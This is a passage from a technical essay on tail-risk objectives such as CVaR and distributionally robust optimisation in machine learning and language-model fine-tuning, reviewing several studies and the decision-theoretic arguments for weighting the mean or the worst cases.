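A model that has learned the right pattern has a high loss on mislabelled examples. If 2% of the labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses, they make up a fifth of the worst 10% of the data and all of the worst 2%. Training on a smaller tail therefore means training on a higher proportion of wrong labels.

In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues showed the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. On the original data, CVaR and χ²-DRO were less accurate than ERM and fluctuated widely during training. The researchers then removed the 200 training examples on which an ERM model had the highest loss, retrained the model, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 examples were gone. Both DRO methods became accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, both deteriorated badly, while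 ERM hardly changed.

The flipped labels are good evidence that DRO is sensitive to errors. The removed examples are harder to interpret, because even ERM predicts reoffending correctly only 69% of the time. Many of these examples were probably accurate records of people who did something unexpected. So the DRO methods may have failed on the original data because the outcomes are hard to predict, even if few records are wrong.

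DORO discards the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and computes the CVaR or χ² objective on the rest. With a batch of 400 examples, ε = 0.01 and s = 0.2, it drops the worst 4 and trains on about 79 of the remaining 396. The table compares worst-group accuracies, in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 69.1 ± 0.1 |
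| CelebA | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 72.2 ± 3.1 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 ± 2.5 | 63.9 ± 4.4 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |

The groups differ from those in the JTT experiments, so the figures are not comparable. Trimming helped on all three datasets, although the gain on COMPAS is tiny and the one on CivilComments could be due to chance. Training also became steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of the worst group's accuracy across epochs fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points, which is still very high.

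Like a robust average, trimming cannot distinguish a wrong label from a rare case on which the model does badly. In the ten-task list, trimming a tenth removes the task with a loss of 2.0 and lowers the CVaR for s = 0.2 from 1.25 to 0.32. If that task is real, the model no longer trains on it, however high its loss becomes. On CelebA, where the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, the best ε was 0.5%, and larger values eventually lowered both the average accuracy and the worst group's accuracy. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the best ε is close to the true share of bad data, but here too, finding it required a validation set with group labels.

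They also prove that if a fraction ε of the data is corrupted and the mean squared loss is finite, the model with the lowest trimmed CVaR has a true CVaR within a constant times √ε of the best attainable. No method can improve on this rate in general. A second theorem bounds the worst group's mean loss, but the bound can be very loose. If σ² is an upper bound on the mean squared loss, then for s = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 the theorem's bound is at least 3.0σ. Even without the theorem, a group with a tenth of the data cannot have a mean loss above σ/√0.1, or about 3.2σ.

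### Tasks that no model can do well

Some tasks have a high loss under every model, for instance because their outcomes are partly random. Suppose two tasks have losses 1 + θ² and (1 − θ)². The first loss can never fall below 1. The worst-case objective is minimised at θ = 0, where both losses are 1, because any move towards θ = 1 would raise the first loss above 1. The second loss therefore stays at 1, although it could fall to 0.

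One can instead minimise the larger excess loss, where a task's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest it can attain. The lowest attainable losses are 1 for the hard task and 0 for the other, so the excess losses are θ² and (1 − θ)². The larger of the two is smallest at θ = 0.5, where the tasks' losses are 1.25 and 0.25. Compared with the worst-case solution, the hard task's loss is 0.25 higher and the other's is 0.75 lower.

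A tail objective can give a task more weight just because its lowest achievable loss is high. ERM avoids this problem because adding a constant to a task's loss raises the mean by the same amount for every θ and so doesn't change the best θ. With equally likely tasks, ERM also picks θ = 0.5 here.

Computing excess loss requires knowing the lowest loss achievable on each task. Finding it means training a separate model for each task or, for MAML, searching for the starting point that suits that task best. This is feasible for a short, fixed list of tasks, and easy in model merging, where a specialist model for each task already exists. It is much less practical when every batch contains new tasks.

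With little data, the estimate of the floor can be very inaccurate even for a single task. Suppose a task is a linear regression with five inputs and noise of variance 1, so the true floor is 1. A specialist fitted to ten examples has an expected squared error of only 0.5 on those examples, because it partly fits the noise. With normally distributed inputs, its expected error on new examples is 2.25. Using 0.5 as the floor overstates the excess loss, while using 2.25 understates it, possibly making it negative. Rare tasks usually have the least data, so the errors tend to be largest for the tasks that a tail objective is meant to help. Excess loss is also a difference between two estimates, and if they are independent, their variances add.

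### When the worst returns are all equal

In reinforcement learning, the return is the total reward in an episode, and the tail is the set of episodes with the lowest returns. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) showed how training on the tail alone can stop all learning.

The standard method samples N episodes and keeps the share s with the lowest returns. Each one changes θ in proportion to R − q, where R is its return and q is the highest return within the tail. If all the returns in the tail are equal, R − q is always zero, so the gradient is zero too. For example, if eight of ten episodes have a return of −32 and the other two succeed, training on the worst 20% changes nothing. It also ignores the two successes, which the model could learn from. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

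Equal losses do not cause this problem for the sine waves, because each loss has its own gradient in θ, whereas the update in this form of reinforcement learning depends on differences between returns. Language models can have a similar problem on prompts where every answer fails.

Greenberg and colleagues' main example is a maze with a short path and a long one. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses 1 point, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path demands a payment that averages 32 points. The average payment across all episodes is therefore only 6.4 points, and the short path has the best average return. But in the worst 5% of episodes, the payment averages about 76 points. Never reaching the target loses only 32 points, so by this measure even wandering is better than taking the short path. The long path is better still, but the standard method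 did not find it. At one point in training, 90% of its episodes reached neither the guard nor the target, and all of these had the same low return.

Their theorem shows how unlikely it is to escape from this situation. Suppose the lowest share β of returns are all equal, with β larger than s. The probability that the method escapes within n updates is then at most

n · exp(−2N(β − s)²).

In any one update, the gradient can be non-zero only if fewer than about sN of the sampled episodes have the lowest return, although the expected number is at least βN. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of such a batch is at most exp(−2N(β − s)²). After any other batch, the model is unchanged, so the next update has the same probability of escape. With N = 400, s = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the probability of escaping within a million updates is at most about 1 in 80 million. If β is only 0.10, the bound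 exceeds 1 after eight updates, so it cannot show whether the method gets stuck.

The remedy has two parts. The first, "soft risk", starts with s = 1 and gradually reduces it to its target, so that the model at first learns from all episodes, including the successful ones. This alone would make training less cautious at the start, so the second part is a sampler that learns which conditions lead to low returns and produces them more often. In the maze, it can adjust how often the guard appears and how much he demands. The model then trains under bad conditions but can still learn from episodes where it handled them well.

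The sampler also makes better use of data than the standard method, which discards 95% of its episodes when s = 0.05. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the tail would cut the variance of the gradient to at most s times its usual value, here a twentieth, if the estimate of q is accurate. The combined method learned to take the long path in the maze. It also achieved better tail and average returns than the standard tail method in simulated driving and in allocating servers to user requests. The combined method requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but harder with a physical robot.

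## Tail objectives in the fine-tuning of language models

After learning from large amounts of text, a language model usually goes through further training on rewards. The developer samples a prompt, the model writes one or more answers, and each answer gets a score, either from another model that has learned to predict human preferences or from a program that checks the result. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Leaving out the penalty, the aim is to maximise

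E_x[E_y[r(x, y)]],

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The inner average is over the answers the model might give to one prompt, and the outer average is over prompts. If each prompt counts as a task, with the negative of its mean reward as its loss, maximising this quantity is the same as minimising the expected risk.

A tail can replace the average over prompts or the average over answers. The tail over prompts contains the prompts on which the model does worst on average. The tail over answers contains the worst answers to a given prompt, even if the model usually handles that prompt well. The table shows three models, each with four equally likely answers to each of two prompts.

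| Model | Rewards on prompt A | Rewards on prompt B | Mean | Mean on the worse prompt | Worst answer, averaged over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 10, 10, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Third | 8, 8, 6, 2 | 8, 6, 6, 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The second model's worst answers are better than the first's, but it does no better on prompt B. The third model does better on its worse prompt, but its worst answers are as bad as the first model's. A user of the first model who gets a bad answer to prompt A can probably get a better one by asking again, but asking again never helps with prompt B.

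### Training on the worst answers

According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), risk-averse fine-tuning of language models started with Chaudhary and colleagues in 2024. The method replaces the average reward over answers to a prompt with the CVaR, here the mean reward of the worst share s of those answers, but still averages over prompts. It ranks the sampled answers by reward and updates the model on the lowest ones. Each value of s requires a separate training run.

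Liu and colleagues train a single model that takes the tail share as an extra input, so that a user can choose it afterwards. They turn the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula around for rewards and give each answer the value

u = η − (η − G)₊/s,

where G is the reward after the penalty and η is a threshold. Each training round has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and a tail share for each.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the model set to that share.
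3. Predict the threshold with a small network and compute u for every answer.
4. Adjust the model to increase the average u, and the network to bring the threshold closer to the level that a share s of the answers falls below.

Suppose four answers have rewards of 5, 3, 2 and −2, the tail share is 0.25 and the threshold is 2. The first three answers all get u = 2. The last is 4 below the threshold, so it gets 2 − 4/0.25 = −14. These four values average −2, which is the mean reward of the worst quarter. Training therefore ignores the difference between a reward of 5 and one of 2 and concentrates on avoiding the worst answer.

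The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 70 million parameters, on three tasks: answering questions without causing harm, completing film reviews positively and continuing text without toxic language. The risk-conditioned model was trained on tail shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested on shares in between. The table shows mean scores for the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers; higher is better.

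| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive reviews, worst 20% | Positive reviews, worst 80% | Non-toxicity, worst 20% | Non-toxicity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.460 | −0.400 |
| Trained for worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Trained for worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
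| Separate model for each share | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 | −0.104 | −0.079 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

The single risk-conditioned model does about as well as separate models trained for each share, with 1% more parameters. The choice of share matters most for the worst answers. On harmlessness, training for the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% raises the worst-20% score by 2.9 points. It also improves the score on the worst 80%, where a model fully optimised for the worst 90% should be close to the best. As with DR-MAML's better averages, this is more likely due to imperfect training than to a tail objective that helps the worst cases without lowering broader scores. The comparison doesn't include a model trained for the plain mean.

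Some of the table's figures are inconsistent. A review's score is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. If the worst 20% average 0.29, the worst 80% can average at most 0.82, but the table has 0.89. The standard deviations for the model before fine-tuning are also the same on all three tasks, although harmlessness has a far wider scale than the other two. The large differences on harmlessness may well be real, but the small differences in this table are not a good basis for choosing between methods.

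### Guarding against later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model can damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) try to prepare a model for this during the earlier stage of training. They consider every model whose answers differ from the trained model's by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ρ, averaged over prompts, and maximise the mean reward of the worst model in this set. Because the limit applies to the average, the set allows for later fine-tuning that changes the answers to some prompts a lot and the others little.

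This is DRO over answers. For a fixed λ, which takes the place of ρ, the objective is the average over prompts of

−λ log E_y[e^(−r/λ)].

This is exponential tilting with t = 1/λ, applied to low rewards instead of high losses, so a smaller λ puts more weight on the worst answers.

For example, suppose one model gets a reward of 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest, while another always gets 0.8. The mean favours the first model, 0.9 to 0.8. With λ = 0.2, the first scores 0.45 and the second still scores 0.8. The first model is more fragile, because changing how often it gives each answer, with a divergence of about 0.51, is enough to make it fail half the time. The same kind of change cannot lower the second model's reward, since all its answers get 0.8.

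To test this, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter language model for mathematics on competition problems. The baseline was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's mean. They then fine-tuned all the models on 25,000 coding examples. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH500 (mathematics problems) and MBPP+ (programming problems).

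| Training on mathematics | MATH500 before coding | MATH500 after coding | MBPP+ after coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| Robust, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| Robust, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| Robust, λ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

With λ = 2, the model kept 22 points more of its mathematical accuracy than under GRPO and learned to code equally well. This value was the best of seven on the same test, so the result somewhat overstates the gain. However, the model kept at least 11 points more than under GRPO with all five values from 0.1 to 2 and with λ = 4.

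In the safety experiments, two models first learned to refuse harmful requests and were then fine-tuned on general instructions or school mathematics. Those with robust training still refused more harmful requests afterwards than those trained with GRPO. This does not seem to be because they learned less from the later fine-tuning, since one of them reached 56.2% on the school mathematics, compared with 55.5% under GRPO. Early in that fine-tuning, when the model had changed little, GRPO had the higher safety reward, as expected from a method that maximises the mean.

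Sabbaghi and colleagues also derive a rule for choosing λ, which sets it to the standard deviation of the rewards divided by √(2ρ), where ρ is the limit on the divergence. They find that the rule predicts the best value for safety, 0.2. However, they use a divergence per token (a word or piece of a word), while the derivation limits the divergence between whole answers. Divergences add up over tokens, so 0.3 per token is 30 for an answer of 100 tokens. With their standard deviation of 0.07, the rule then gives λ ≈ 0.009 instead of 0.09. Choosing λ by experiment is therefore safer.

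The robust objective gives more weight to bad answers, but the tests measure average accuracy and refusal rates over prompts. They do not measure whether the model improved on the prompts it handled worst, though they are good evidence that it forgets less.

### Preference games and the worst prompts

Some methods train a language model on comparisons between answers instead of a reward for each one. A judge model estimates the probability that one answer is better than another, and the language model learns to beat an opponent, usually a copy of itself. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) replace the average win probability with a measure that gives more weight to the comparisons an answer is likely to lose.

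For instance, suppose an answer has a win probability of 0.9 against six of eight opposing answers, 0.3 against the seventh and 0.1 against the eighth. Its mean win probability is 0.725, but its CVaR for the worst quarter is only 0.2. This tail is over the opponent's answers to a single prompt, not over prompts or the model's own answers, so better results on the worst prompts would be a side effect of training.

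Horwitz and colleagues included the worst prompts in their tests. They fine-tuned a model with two billion parameters and compared its answers with those of eight opponents. An answer won only if a judge preferred it and a second model rated it safer. The four test sets, of about 100 prompts each, were a random set, one where helpfulness and safety conflicted, one with severe safety problems and one with mild ones.

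Their robustness ratio is the mean win rate on the worst quarter of prompts divided by the mean on all prompts. The best risk-sensitive model, which used entropic risk, raised the average ratio over the four sets from 65.6% to 69.7%. However, the ratio can rise even when a model gets worse on both measures. If the overall win rate falls from 60% to 50% and the worst quarter's falls from 36% to 32%, the ratio rises from 60% to 64%. The next table therefore gives the change in the worst quarter's win rate, in percentage points. The setting τ controls the strength of the entropic risk, and the extragradient method adds a look-ahead step to each update.

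| Training | Random | Conflict | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic, τ = 5 | +2.1 | +3.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Entropic, τ = 10 | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 |
| Entropic, τ = 5, extragradient | +6.3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −4.7 |
| CVaR, worst 25% | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| CVaR, worst 12.5% | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

With risk-sensitive training, the worst quarter did worse than the baseline in seven of these twenty comparisons, although Horwitz and colleagues write that such training consistently improves the tail. Only one of the five models improved on all four sets. On the mild set, four of the five did worse than the baseline.

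The baseline also makes the gains hard to interpret. It is an ordinary model trained against one opposing answer at a time, whereas the appendix describes risk-sensitive training against eight. Using more opposing answers may help even without a tail objective. The appendix includes an ordinary model also trained against eight, and on random prompts it was largely indistinguishable from the risk-sensitive models. The gains in the table are largest on random prompts, so much of that improvement probably comes from the extra opposing answers. On the severe prompts, the risk-sensitive models did better than this second ordinary model, which is better evidence that the objective itself helps.

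With 100 prompts, the worst quarter contains 25 and the worst eighth only 12 or 13. On random prompts, the win rate on the worst eighth rose from 27.1% to 37.1% in the best case, with margins of ±12.3 and ±9.5 points. As with the sine curves, noise makes the tail look worse than it is. If a model had a true win rate of 50% on every prompt and each estimate came from 32 independent comparisons, the worst quarter would average about 39%, giving a ratio of 78% instead of 100%. The risk-sensitive models gave more consistent answers to the same prompt, so less noise could explain part of their higher ratio.

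Two other models in this study were trained with objectives that weight prompts by group. Horwitz and colleagues call one of them group DRO, but according to the appendix it uses fixed weights in the ratio 1:2:4:8 for safe, mild, medium and severe prompts. It therefore minimises a reweighted mean instead of the worst group's loss. The other uses the CVaR across the same groups. Both models' win rates on random prompts were a few points below those of the risk-sensitive models. The framework also allows for groups of people with different preferences, but the experiments do not test this, so they do not show whether a tail objective would serve people in a minority better.

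### When the score itself is wrong

Many of these results depend on learned scores. Liu and colleagues measure the tail with the task's reward or cost model, and warn that training on such a model can lead to superficial improvements. They also used a different language model to compare the answers for safety. It chose the separately trained models' answers over the risk-conditioned model's 49% to 56% of the time, depending on the task and tail share, which supports the claim that the models perform similarly. But a win rate counts all answers equally, so it does not measure how the worst ones compare.

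In the preference games, the same judge provides the training signal and half of the test. The model that rates safety is not used in training, but it is not fully independent of the judge, because the judge was trained partly on safety labels from the collection that supplied the training prompts.

A tail objective can only remove bad answers that the scoring model gives low scores to. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are harmful, and the scoring model gives low scores to four in five of them. Even if training eliminated all of those and the measured tail looked fine, about 1% of answers would still be harmful, and they would make up the true worst 1%. The scoring model may also give low scores to harmless answers, which wastes training on them, much as wrong labels do in classification. Liu and colleagues suggest having people score several answers to each prompt and averaging the lowest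 scores, which would catch both kinds of error if the people judge correctly.

### Why the hardest prompts can teach nothing

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so training does not need a learned reward. But a tail objective over prompts would choose those with the lowest success rates, which can leave the model with almost nothing to learn from. GRPO compares the reward for each answer with the mean reward for all the sampled answers to the same prompt. If every answer fails, the rewards are all equal to the mean, and the prompt contributes no learning signal from the reward. This resembles the "blindness to success" of Greenberg and colleagues, except that here the group may contain no successes.

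If each answer succeeds independently with probability p, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate on the prompt | Chance that a group of eight gives a signal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

At a success rate of 1%, it takes about 13 groups of eight, or 104 answers, to get one group with a signal. Very easy prompts are just as uninformative, but a tail objective would not select them.

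*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of choosing better prompts. The first generates answers for more prompts than necessary and keeps only the prompts with mixed results. This method guarantees a training signal but uses a lot of computation on answers it then discards.

The second kind of method predicts each prompt's success rate from earlier results, and so avoids generating those answers. One such method, MoPPS, keeps a separate estimate for every prompt. The estimate changes slowly when the model rarely answers the prompt. With a uniform prior, for example, eight failures in a row lower the estimate from 50% to only 10%. The estimate also becomes outdated as the model improves on other prompts.

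Qu and colleagues instead train one small network on the results from all prompts. Because the network learns from related prompts, it can estimate the difficulty of one that the model has never tried. Their method, GPS, selects prompts of intermediate predicted difficulty and favours variety within each batch, so that the model does not keep training on near-duplicates. They prove that the best possible predictor using all the results is at least as accurate as the best one using only a prompt's own results, though a trained network may not be as accurate as the best possible predictor. They report that GPS trains models up to twice as fast as random selection does, and requires up to 69% fewer generated answers than selecting prompts by measured results.

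The earlier method for sampling sine-wave and robot tasks also predicted difficulty, but it chose tasks with high predicted losses. GPS chooses prompts of intermediate predicted difficulty because a prompt that almost always fails gives GRPO little learning signal. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it is not a tail objective, because the prompts with the lowest success rates get less training and benefit only if what the model learns from easier prompts carries over to them.

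## Arguments for the mean and for the tail

Even if tail training works perfectly, someone has to decide whether a lower loss on the worst tasks is worth a higher mean loss. In the two-task example, a tail share of 0.2 lowers the rare task's loss by more than a third but nearly doubles the mean loss. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, contains arguments for prioritising the mean and for prioritising the worst tasks. In its terms, a randomly drawn task is a gamble, and choosing θ means choosing between gambles.

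### Putting the aversion into the loss scale

The best-known argument for minimising an average is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its entry on rivals to expected utility, gives four axioms:

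- Completeness: of any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes which of them is better.

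Anyone who satisfies all four conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. For losses, this means that some function v gives the badness of each loss ℓ, and the person prefers the lottery with the lowest E[v(ℓ)].

A dislike of large losses then belongs in v. Suppose the choice is between a sure loss of 1 and an even chance of losing 0 or 1.8. The gamble has the lower mean loss, 0.9, but a cautious person may prefer the sure loss. Squaring the losses reflects this preference, because the sure loss then averages 1 and the gamble 1.62. A developer who accepts the axioms and has this preference should run ERM on squared losses. Exponential tilting is also compatible with the axioms, because minimising the entropic risk is the same as minimising the mean of e^(tℓ).

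The theorem therefore supports minimising the mean of some transformed loss, but it doesn't determine the transformation.

### Many small losses

Another argument for the mean comes from the law of large numbers. Over many independent repetitions of a gamble, the average result is very likely to be close to the expected value. Suppose a company runs a model on 10,000 independent tasks a year and bears the total loss. If the losses occur in the proportions of the ten-task list, the total is about 3,300, with a standard deviation of 57. A model with a loss of 0.4 on every task would have a total loss of 4,000.

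On single tasks, the second model has the better CVaR: its average loss over the worst fifth of tasks is 0.4, against 1.25 for the first model. But the first model's yearly loss averages only about 3,380 over its worst fifth of years, so the company should choose it even if it cares only about its bad years.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* lists several objections to arguments of this kind. People make many decisions only once or a few times. The trials may not be independent, as when one failed course of antibiotics makes the next more likely to fail. The value of a result may also depend on earlier results. Finally, the law of large numbers makes it only highly probable that the average result will be close to the expected value.

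Dependence between tasks can reverse the company's choice. If a single draw determines the type of all 10,000 tasks in a year, the total loss is 20,000 in one year out of ten, 5,000 in another and 1,000 in the other eight. The worst fifth of years then average 12,500, and a company worried about bad years should prefer the steady 4,000. Adding up losses also makes no sense if one large loss ends the series, for instance by destroying the robot.

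The long-run argument favours minimising the mean of the original losses, while the theorem also allows minimising the mean of any rescaling of them. A reader of *On expected utility, part 1* points out in a comment that someone making very many independent choices between money lotteries should pick the highest expected amount of money each time, even if their utility is not proportional to wealth.

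### How the CVaR breaks the independence axiom

No choice of v can reproduce the ranking by CVaR. With s = 0.5, the sure loss of 1 has a CVaR of 1 and the even chance of 0 or 1.8 has a CVaR of 1.8, so the sure loss is better. Now suppose a fair coin toss comes first, giving a loss of 10 on heads and the chosen option on tails. Both mixtures have a CVaR of 10, because the loss of 10 fills the worst half. But by the independence axiom, the sure loss should still be strictly better.

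The argument for the axiom is that the choice matters only if the coin lands tails, so what happens on heads should be irrelevant. For a model, the loss of 10 could come from tasks that no model can do. If these make up half of all tasks, minimising the CVaR gives no reason to prefer a model that does better on the other half.

Mixing both options with a good outcome can reverse the ranking. If heads means a loss of 0 instead of 10, the first mixture has a loss of 1 half the time, so its CVaR is 1. The second has a loss of 1.8 a quarter of the time, so its CVaR, the average over the worst half, is (1.8 + 0)/2 = 0.9, and someone who minimises the CVaR now prefers the gamble.

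### Plans that a later decision overturns

The same property causes trouble when decisions follow one another. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example in which an agent maximises its mean reward over the worst tenth of outcomes. Its first move gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it has to choose between a safe option, which gives 0, and a risky one, which gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

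Before the first move, the worst tenth of cases are exactly those in which the second choice arises. The mean over these cases is 0 if the agent plans to play safe and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 if it plans to take the risk, so it plans to take the risk. But when the second choice arrives, the worst tenth of the risky option's outcomes has a mean of −2, so the agent plays safe. An agent that foresaw this would give up as much as 0.7 to have the safe option removed in advance.

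Gagne and Dayan describe two remedies. One is to commit to the original plan. This amounts to raising the tail share from 10% to 100% at the second choice, because an agent that reaches that choice is already in the worst tenth. The other is to nest the measure, so that each stage uses the CVaR of the next stage's CVaRs. Nesting makes choices consistent but can make them extremely cautious. In an extended version of the example, the agent accepts a guaranteed −4 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of −5.

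Few measures avoid the problem altogether. Cohen (2010), in *What risk measures are time consistent for all filtrations?*, considered coherent measures that stay consistent regardless of the order in which information arrives. When no single outcome has positive probability, the only such measures are an expectation under fixed probabilities and the worst case. The entropic risk is also consistent, but it isn't coherent, because doubling every loss does not double the risk.

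Kupper and Schachermayer proved that a time-consistent risk measure must be entropic if it depends only on the distribution of the final loss. In *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) prove that two periods are enough for this result. They also argue that depending only on the distribution is a very strong condition, because it ignores when people learn the outcome. If the measure may also depend on that timing, many nested measures become possible, including nested CVaR.

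The inconsistency is harmless for much of the training discussed so far, because a developer who chooses θ once, before the tasks arrive, makes no later decision that could depart from the plan. The inconsistency matters more for a robot that re-evaluates its risk in the middle of a task.

### Letting the whole gamble matter

Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) denies that rationality requires the independence axiom. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a 50% chance of a million dollars adds the same value to a gamble in expected utility theory whatever the other possible outcomes are, but Buchak thinks the value it adds may depend on the gamble as a whole.

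The encyclopedia's entry on rival theories illustrates this with two coffee drinkers. One cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys every cup equally but is very reluctant to give up a guaranteed one. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences by saying that the second cup is worth less than the first, which is true only of the drinker who cannot tolerate a second cup.

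Buchak adds a risk function r, which rises from 0 to 1. Put the outcomes in order from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The calculation starts from the worst outcome, which is guaranteed as a minimum, and adds each possible improvement with a weight r(p) that depends on its probability p. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with probability one half gets a weight of only one quarter, so the worse outcomes matter more than they do in expected utility.

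Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) allows a famous pair of preferences known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Under ordinary expected utility, with the utility of getting nothing set to 0, the first preference requires 0.1u($5m) > 0.11u($1m) and the second requires the reverse. But with r(p) = p² and utilities of 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, the preferred option has the higher REU in both choices, by 0.020 to 0.012 in the first and 1 to 0.990 in the second.

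Putting all caution into the utility function also causes a problem. Rabin proved that an expected utility maximiser who, at every level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. Very few people who decline the small bet would want to decline the larger one regardless of the possible gain.

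Minimising the CVaR corresponds to a risk function that stays at 0 until p reaches 1 − s and then rises in a straight line to 1. Buchak's argument does not quite support this function, because the argument requires every possible improvement to make some difference, and improvements outside the tail leave the CVaR unchanged. An average of the mean and the CVaR meets this requirement. With equal weights and s = 0.2, the two-task example gives θ = 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the mean alone and 0.25 for the CVaR alone.

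Defenders of expected utility can redescribe the outcomes. For example, winning nothing after giving up a certain million could count as "nothing, and regret", with a lower utility than plain nothing. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. But the theory may then rule out almost no preferences. In training, a redescribed loss would have to depend on the losses on all the other tasks, which would effectively make it a tail objective.

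Buchak's argument allows a developer to give extra weight to the worst tasks but does not require it. As Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is sufficient for rational preference and denies only that it is necessary. A developer who does give the worst tasks extra weight also has to accept that the result depends on how outcomes are grouped. If the worst task on the ten-task list and one of the good tasks count as a single task with their average loss, the mean stays at 0.33, but the CVaR for s = 0.2 falls from 1.25 to 1.05.

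### Coherence and another kind of mixing

Unlike the VaR, the CVaR satisfies the axioms of coherence described earlier, which Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed in *Coherent Measures of Risk*.

Gagne and Dayan note that the CVaR also fits Yaari's "dual theory" of choice, which keeps the axioms of expected utility except that its version of independence concerns mixing amounts instead of probabilities. Averaging each option with a loss of 10, instead of tossing a coin between them, turns the sure loss of 1 into a sure 5.5 and the gamble into an even chance of 5 or 5.9. At s = 0.5 the CVaRs are 5.5 and 5.9, so the sure loss remains better. Averaging keeps the outcomes in the same order, so the same ones stay in the tail, whereas the coin toss pushed the original options out of it.

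The objectives satisfy different combinations of these conditions:

| Objective | Independence | Coherence | Consistency over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR, with s strictly between 0 and 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Worst case | No | Yes | Yes |
| VaR | No | No | No |
| Entropic risk | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the mean satisfies all three. Coherence is a good reason to choose the CVaR over the VaR, but not over the mean, and it doesn't determine what tail share to use.

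### Not knowing the task distribution

So far the probabilities have been known. Suppose instead that a third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities explains both choices, because the first implies that the probability of black is below one third and the second implies that it is above one third. Dislike of unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion.

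Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, model it with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and value each option at its lowest expected utility over the set. Suppose the share of black balls could be anything from 1/9 to 5/9. The minimum chances of winning are then 1/3 for red, 1/9 for black, 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 4/9 for "red or yellow", which is consistent with the choices.

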